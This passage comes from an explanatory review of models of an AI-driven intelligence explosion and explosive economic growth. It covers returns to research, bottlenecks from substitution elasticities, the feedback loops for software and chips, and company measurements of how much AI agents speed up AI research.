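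As the date approaches, the forecast's range narrows in months but stays just as wide relative to the time left. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the time left is always most likely to be between about two and seven times the current average doubling time. When doublings take a month on average, that means two to seven months.

Recognising the acceleration is also hard. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer, with much better data than a real one would have, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows exactly what kind of acceleration to look for. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, this observer needs about 6.6 months to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error, and ten months then remain on average. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs about 17 months, and less than two remain.

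In the same example, a response that takes a year to prepare must begin while AI's average doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The example starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late for a 95% chance.

Uncertainty about r adds a chance of much later dates, because acceleration is very slow when r is only just above 1. Li and colleagues converted one published range for r, 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. They stress that these figures, too, illustrate the model and are not predictions about AI.

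### Four sources of friction

Chan and colleagues name four things that counteract the loop, but the standard model includes only diminishing returns, through λ and β. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, though most of the margins of error extend below 1. They note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

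**Compute and data.** AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Suppose they can judge a new training method only by an experiment that uses 1% of the computing power of a full training run. If a developer has enough chips for 50 such experiments a year, a million more AI researchers could help it choose better experiments but not run more of them. More efficient software might not allow more experiments either. If it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs equally, the developer will use what it frees up to train a more powerful model, which requires larger experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, but researchers can already predict some large-scale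 results from very small tests.

Data may run short too, because the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models get around this by generating their own attempts and learning from those that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI system can make a change, run a test and measure the result. It is harder to use in biology, where checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

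**Hard-to-automate tasks.** The standard model begins with full automation and treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the second assumption implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

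Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks, including improvements in quality. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research, while if only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks.

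How much human work limits AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Suppose AI did 90% of the tasks at unlimited speed and all the human researchers moved to the remaining 10%. If tasks could not replace one another at all, research output could rise at most tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.61, which Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the limit would be about 370-fold. Research in the model can therefore accelerate without ever being fully automated, if the human share of tasks shrinks quickly enough.

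Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that r is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges of the inputs. This share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. AI that could do almost every research task might still fail to start an explosion if the cost of running it did not fall fast enough.

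**Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't simply make the chips run faster. This is Ord's minimum generation time in practice. Developers might get around it by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

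### Software, chips and chip factories

The models so far keep the number of chips fixed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, adds two slower loops, one in which AI improves the chips and one in which it builds more of them. The table gives the paper's very rough odds that each loop could keep accelerating by itself once AI had fully automated the work, assuming regulation and other human obstacles did not slow it down.

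| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to make a new stock of chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

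The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That alone puts r at about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. But chip production is slow because a factory takes years to build, while a better training method can be in use within months.

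Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI developers have detailed records of how their own staff do it. They expect chip research to take longer, because chip designers and engineers pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and many of their experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

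Loops that are too weak to accelerate alone may accelerate together, because their values of r roughly add up. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology had an r of 0.6, their combined r would be about 1.3. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and a 90% chance for all three loops. Their estimates for the separate loops are not independent, because all three loops would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help in research.

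They describe three scenarios. In the rapid case, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster, so the later loops start quickly. In the bumpy case, software improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until the chip industry catches up. In the gradual case, software and chip technology can't accelerate by themselves. AI progress continues at about its early-2020s pace and speeds up only as robots build more chip factories, so AI far beyond human ability arrives after a long industrial expansion.

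## Models of the whole economy

Robots that can build chip factories could presumably also build houses, power stations and more robots. Models of AI research leave out most of this production. Economists have growth models that cover the whole economy, and growth in them usually becomes explosive if machines can replace human labour. Those who doubt this result mostly use the same kind of model, but they expect the tasks that machines cannot do to hold back the rest of the economy, perhaps for decades.

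### A workforce that output can buy

Growth models treat output as the result of capital (machines, buildings and software), labour and technology. An economy can turn part of its output into more machines but not into more workers, at least since people stopped having more children as they became richer. If the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A tenth excavator, for example, adds little to what a building crew of three can do. Growth then depends on technology that makes each worker more productive, and in rich countries it has been about 2% a year.

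Suppose instead that machines can do everything workers do. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines, because a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, focus on how many machines a machine can build in a year. If it can build one, and people put 35% of output into new machines while 5% of the old ones wear out, the economy grows by 30% a year without any inventions. If technology also improves, so that a machine can build one copy of itself this year and two next year, the growth rate keeps rising.

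How fast a digital workforce could grow depends partly on the cost of computing. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the full version of Epoch AI's review, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. In a model with no technological progress, AI workers at that price would produce growth of 30% a year if people saved a fifth of their income, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country. But nobody knows how much computing a brain does. If it does ten times as much as they assumed, people would have to save everything they earn to get the same growth. The price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, a pace that would make up a tenfold difference in eight or nine years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which physical work would need.

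Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) combined this reasoning with the long-run record. It noted that AI might restore the old loop between people and ideas, and that models economists built to explain steady modern growth also tend to produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour.

Davidson gave explosive growth this century at least a one in ten chance, but also thought it quite plausible that growth would stagnate. If ideas keep getting harder to find and AI does not replace researchers, a population that stops growing will eventually have too few researchers to sustain growth. On this view, steady 2% growth is temporary, which makes it a weaker default than it seems.

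### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek separate two kinds of automation that people often discuss together: automating the production of goods and services, and automating research. Automating production has the more dependable effect on growth.

In one model, growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy cannot build. Those inputs are now mainly workers, who receive about two thirds of income, so technological progress of 1.3% a year produces growth of about 2%. If machines replaced the workers, only land and natural resources would be left. If 5% of income went to these, the same technological progress would produce growth of 26% a year.

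This could happen even if machines never became cheaper. If it is possible at some cost to build a machine that can do any job, and wages keep rising, the machine will eventually cost less than the worker. This is a good argument that full automation will come at some point, but it can't be used to predict when.

Automating research alone could do much less. For the economy as a whole, a widely used estimate puts the returns to research effort, r, at about one third, far below the estimates for AI software. Automated research would then speed up growth for a while but could not sustain it. With the population growing by 1% a year, technology's long-run growth rate would rise only from 0.33% to 0.5%. The temporary boost could still be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones,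 if software were as efficient as the brain. That number has doubled about every ten months. (Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million for OpenAI alone came from counting tokens, so these figures are good only as orders of magnitude.)

The value of r might be higher for machines, because average ability has probably fallen as more people have become researchers, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI researcher. Correcting for this raises the estimate of r from one third to about three fifths. However, profits could limit the pace of research even when researchers are plentiful, because companies have little reason to pay for an invention if they expect rivals to overtake it within weeks.

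Automating both research and production creates a much stronger feedback loop, because better technology raises output, which funds more machines to do research. Growth accelerates if the sum of r and the percentage by which 1% more capital raises output is above 1. At present, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.4%, so even with fully automated research the sum would be about 0.72, using Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.32 for r. If production were fully automated too, the sum would be 1.32, or 1.27 if land keeps a 5% share. The sum would reach 1 when 1% more capital raises output by 0.68%, well short of full automation.

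*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to an economy with many sectors, where discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, as with the loops for software and chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

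Most estimates of r for software research suggest that it is close to the threshold by itself. If so, a small contribution from elsewhere can be enough to cross it, which makes it less surprising that 5% has so large an effect. But the six years begin when software research is completely automated, which no company had achieved by late 2026. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, and most of the dispute is about whether it would.

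### How weak links limit output

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the bottleneck argument its standard form in 2019. In their model, output requires many different tasks, all of which are essential. When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the others. Trammell and Korinek explain that growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is 1% and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, the economy grows about 2% a year, provided machines are plentiful. An economy could therefore automate for a century without growing any faster, which is roughly what happened. Growth explodes in this model too if machines eventually do everything, including research.

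With an elasticity of one half, the economy works like a journey whose total time is the sum of its stages. If a stage that takes 2% of the time becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes 98% as long. Similarly, if tasks that account for a share s of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). That is 1.02 for a share of 2%, 2 for half the economy and 10 for 90% of it.

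*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general formula, which raises 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. The table shows how much output rises at three elasticities. The formula leaves out the effect of workers and machines moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which the last column adds.

| Share that becomes infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 0.5, freed resources move |
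|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.04× |
| One third | 1.2× | 1.5× | 3.4× | 2.3× |
| Half | 1.3× | 2× | 8× | 4× |
| 90% | 2.7× | 10× | 1,000× | 100× |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer at an elasticity of one half. The second row corresponds to Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good AI for this work would raise output by less than a fifth. The shares measure spending rather than the number of tasks, and spending moves towards whatever remains scarce. For example, people spend a small part of their income on computing power because it has become vastly cheaper since the 1970s.

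The elasticity of substitution between tasks greatly affects the models' results, and nobody has measured it well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, but that is for how easily capital replaces labour, which is a different quantity. If the elasticity between tasks were 1 or above, infinite productivity in a single task would make total output infinite. Calculators have made people vastly more productive at arithmetic without a comparable rise in total output, so a value below 1 seems right, but that doesn't rule out any of the values in the table.

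Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one, an approach they call "heroic". By their estimates, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the private sector's later productivity growth would not have happened, even with existing machines still getting better. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in the private sector would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

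They then ran the model forward, including the automation of research. If machines keep their 3.6-point advantage, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage is 9.5 points, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

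In the slow scenario, the growth rate still rises towards 19% a year, though this takes centuries. That figure depends on the population growing by 1% a year for ever. With a constant population, the same formula gives long-run growth of zero. The strength of the feedback is 0.95 in the model and the threshold is 1, so a small increase could make growth explosive.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones says that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that growth may well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the great majority of the weak links. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reads it on his blog Conversable Economist as a reason to expect modest effects on growth for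 "a decade or two". In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones gave the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the first successful desert race. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His disagreement with people who expect an explosion in growth is mostly about timing.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to research and argues that cleverer AI need not mean much faster discovery. In his model, a small improvement in machines speeds up research only in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's budget, making them 10% better raises the pace of research by about 2%. As machines improve further at the same tasks, their share of the budget falls, and so does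 the benefit of the next improvement.

At an elasticity of one half, infinitely capable AI on half of all research tasks would make research four times as fast for the same money, which is a large but one-time gain. The effect on economic output would be smaller, because the economy that uses the results has bottlenecks of its own. The objection is strongest where research needs slow physical work, such as testing a drug in patients, and weakest for software.

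### When the automated share keeps rising

The table's figures assume that AI takes over a fixed share of the economy and then stops, but it might continue. Suppose machines take over tasks worth one percentage point of the original economy every year, at an elasticity of one half and with nobody changing jobs. Going from 50% to 51% raises output by 2%, going from 90% to 91% raises it by 11%, and going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Growth accelerates even though the pace of automation is constant, because removing each bottleneck raises output by more than removing the one before. If people and machines move to the remaining tasks, growth passes 30% a year with 8% of the tasks still left to automate.

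Slow growth during the first half of automation is weak evidence against explosive growth later. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow scenario in three versions: one in which machines eventually do every task, one in which 3% of tasks always need a person, and one in between. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first version but falls to 0.5% a year in the second, the rate at which people improve at the remaining work. That work might include running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

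So whether growth gets a modest boost or becomes explosive depends on whether any essential tasks stay out of machines' reach and on how many years machines need to take over the others. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, several of which rest on one of these two factors. They judged five "unlikely" to prevent it and the other four "very unlikely".

One of the better objections to explosive growth is that automation could be slow. Suppose full automation would multiply world output by 10,000. If that took 80 years, output would grow 12% a year, which is far faster than it ever has but not explosive. If it took 35 years, output would grow 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years, because the hardest tasks probably don't need that much more computing than the easiest. They concede that general-purpose robots could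 be an exception.

Regulation could also keep people in jobs that machines can do. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the profits from evading them would be enormous. They note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, and smugglers defeated both bans. This illustrates how hard it is to keep a technology from countries that want it. It is weaker evidence about the rules a country makes for itself, such as requiring a human judge, which are the ones that would create a lasting bottleneck.

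People may prefer other people for some services, as they prefer to watch human chess players although computers play better. Even if people had to do a quarter of all tasks for this reason, and the elasticity were as low as one third, automating the rest would raise output about eightfold. Growth would be explosive if that rise took eight years, but 7% a year if it took thirty. Unreliable AI could have a similar effect if people had to supervise it closely.

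The nine objections are each weak, and because they are not independent, together they count for less than nine independent ones would. If extra intelligence turns out to be very useful, it will help people get around most bottlenecks. If it does not, automation will be slower and less profitable, and regulation will be easier to maintain. Allowing for this, Erdil and Besiroglu arrived at their roughly even odds, and considered any estimate below 20% unreasonable if AI can do nearly all work. Their replies to the objections are not independent either, since a wrong assumption about the elasticity would weaken several of them at once.

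The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that might show, from ordinary economic statistics, whether a singularity is approaching. If machines were becoming good enough substitutes for workers to cause one, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise, among other signs. He concluded in 2021 that a singularity was not near. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share in American private business was 33% in both 1975 and 2000 and had risen to 42% by 2023. That is one of the signs, but productivity growth has not sped up.

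Neither sign is a reliable warning. In the middle version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates while capital's share stays close to its present level. Nordhaus himself observed, as Trammell and Korinek report, that wages would rise rapidly along with output as long as machines remained even slightly imperfect replacements for people.

### Why the projections differ so much

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% over ten years. Epoch AI's GATE model, described in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), is at the other extreme. Under the model's standard settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and explosive growth begins when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

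Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. It gave growth of 23% for 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. It implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the largest announced project, and they could not fully explain why investors disagreed. They then added three obstacles to the model: developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. The model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology through companies, which would both reduce growth, and general technological progress, which would increase it.

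Anthropic's economists and their co-authors produced scenarios between these extremes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) describes the American economy in 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. Output would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI. Financial Express gives the totals as $34.1, $36.3 and $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and growth reaches 15% a year, which is half the threshold for explosive growth. The scenarios have no probabilities attached.

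| Projection | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI improves production, with no speed-up of research | Output less than 2% higher after ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | An effect like that of the internet | Output 1.6% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI can do half of knowledge work, but companies use only part of that ability | Output 8.3% higher in 2030 |
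| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does almost half of cognitive work | Output 32% higher in 2030, growing 15% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Machines improve as in the past | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | All machines improve like computers | Growth near 10% by 2040, infinite income before 2060 |
| Potlogea and Ho, with obstacles | AI can do 40% of tasks | Growth of 12% a year |
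| Potlogea and Ho, standard | AI can do 30% of tasks | Growth above 20% a year |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Infinite output within six years |

These differences come from what the models include and assume, not from rival schools of economics. Anton Korinek is an author of both the model that reaches a singularity in six years and the one whose most extreme case is 15% growth. The second model excludes most of what drives the first. In it, physical tasks limit research, robots do not improve rapidly, and some of the feedback between research and automation is missing. Faster research therefore adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say that the model cannot produce a singularity and that its research effects are probably a lower bound. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves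 out research and covers only production. It depends on debatable inputs too. When Aghion and Bunel changed some of them, the estimated increase in productivity growth rose from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to 0.7.

How fast automation happens matters at least as much as the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios use the same equations and the same elasticity, and differ mainly in how quickly machines improve. The three scenarios for 2030 also share an elasticity of one half, but the largest effect is twenty times the smallest.

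The formulas above can be used to compare how the speed of automation and bottlenecks affect growth. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up 30% of the economy. With GATE's standard elasticity of about 0.6, and with all the freed workers and machines moving to other tasks, output rises about 2.5-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 and none of them moving, it rises by 17%. If the change takes five years, it adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth in the first case and 3 in the second. If it takes thirty years, it adds about 3 and 0.5. Spreading the same automation over thirty years instead of five lowers growth about as much as replacing the mildest bottlenecks in these models with the most severe.

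## Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

Researchers can measure how AI affects AI research today, though they cannot yet observe a fully automated AI laboratory. Some estimate r from past progress. Others measure activity inside AI companies, or give AI systems research problems and grade the results. Their findings conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

### Estimating r from past progress

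To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured software progress by the estimated rate at which better software had cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, and effort by the number of papers published in each field. Language models had the highest r, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The other two ranges, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1, so these data can't rule out progress that slows down after full automation.

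Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because they can miss work done in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, but the idea came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model software tripled. If computing makes up two-thirds of research inputs, as they assume, total inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. That puts r at about 0.96, half the estimate for language models based on paper counts.

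Other errors could make the estimate of r too low or too high. OpenAI borrows ideas from academic researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than its own, and including them would raise the estimate. But Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew throughout the period, and some inventions help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when there is a lot of computing power. An estimate that credits all of those gains to software will be too high for a company with a fixed number of chips.

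The largest correction to r accounts for the computing that experiments need. Past estimates come from a period when researchers and chips both became more plentiful, but automating research would multiply only the researchers. If labour makes up a third of research inputs, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1, r shrinks to a third of its estimated value. Even the highest central estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6. The size of this correction depends heavily on how well extra researchers can make up for experiments they lack the computing to run.

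### Whether researchers can replace experiments

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how easily computing and staff can replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should therefore buy far more computing per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

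In the first version of the analysis, computing per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in its relative price (an elasticity of 2.58). With an elasticity that high, researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully. The correction for experiments then drops out, and whether progress accelerates depends on the uncorrected r.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero. At zero, a million more researchers would add nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion from software alone implausible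 in that case.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time, but nobody has shown that it did.

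### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues study today's AI rather than a fully automated future. They ask whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

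1. **From research effort to better algorithms.** This is r again. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. **From better algorithms to more capable AI.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points, which makes this elasticity 6.5 in their units.
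3. **From more capable AI to research effort.** Nobody has measured this one properly.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. If the first two numbers are 1 and 6.5, the third has to be at least 0.15, which means each point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient and the index rises by 7 points. At 15% a point, research effort nearly triples, which is about enough to triple efficiency again. At 5% a point, effort rises by only 40% and the loop fades.

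The estimate for the third number is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no good evidence that AI made engineers faster, and METR's 2025 trial found that it slowed experienced open-source developers down. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. Starting from no gain, a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

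Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the work that people do. If labour makes up a third of research inputs, the figure of 9% a point falls to about 3%. But tripling each year is an old and cautious estimate of algorithmic progress. A more recent estimate in their paper is tenfold a year, which would halve the threshold to about 7%. The loop would then be past the threshold only if the fourfold gain were real and applied to experiments as well as people. That seems unlikely, so they are probably right that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration.

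There are signs of a recent rise, which an average since early 2025 can hide. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this analysis, judge that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

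The effect of crossing the threshold might not last. AI could speed up some parts of the work but not others, which would produce a spurt followed by a stall. For example, if software already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast. AI progress can also accelerate below the threshold, since companies use their growing revenue to buy more chips.

### What the companies report

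By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes. Several agents can run at once, including those that other agents start. By October, the figure had reached 5.7 per researcher, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Neither figure measures the value of the work, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds something new.

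The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, although OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. OpenAI links the rise to the use of agents but notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

In its second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Staff choose which tasks to delegate, so these rates depend on those choices as well as on the agents' ability. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI's specialists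 mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, though one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research work in August 2026, but this figure likewise doesn't measure how much faster the work got done. Even if agents make coding ten times faster, researchers still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. When code is easier to write, people also tend to write code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before.

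Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate researchers' output from the amount of code they merge. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models that Kwa tried imply that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about code quality is a strong one.

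In its staff survey, OpenAI asked respondents what share of their team they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The estimate relies on people's judgement about a hypothetical trade, but they had to consider what they would lose, which a direct question about productivity doesn't require.

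| Measurement | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8× | Lines of code per day |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4× | Their own estimate of their productivity |
| Agents at OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 to 1 | Agents' running time compared with human working time |
| Kwa's calculation | Above 2× | A researcher's total output, inferred from code |
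| METR's survey of technical workers, May 2026 | 1.4× to 2× | Their own estimate of their productivity |
| Survey of OpenAI's research staff, 2026 | About 1.7× | Productivity, inferred from the people they would give up |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Below 2× | Pace of Anthropic's AI research |

The figures mostly get smaller the more directly they measure progress itself. They can all be roughly right, because a gain in human productivity raises the overall pace by less, though how much less is disputed. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research is very sceptical of this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough, rather than the roughly fortyfold that Anthropic's statement implies.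 If labour makes up a third of research inputs and the elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling the pace would take an eightfold gain, and a fourfold gain would multiply the pace by about 1.6.

Measuring AI progress directly avoids these conversions but brings other problems. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That speed-up began ten months before Claude Code was released, so coding agents can't have caused it, and it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two versions are comparable, the more recent speed-up is modest, and more computing power could account for it. METR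 (2026) adds that such measures always lag, because progress shows up only once a model exists.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

In controlled tests, researchers give AI systems a research problem and compare their work with people's. AI does best when the goal is clear and a computer can score the result. In CORE-Bench, an AI system must rerun a published paper's code and reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on this benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

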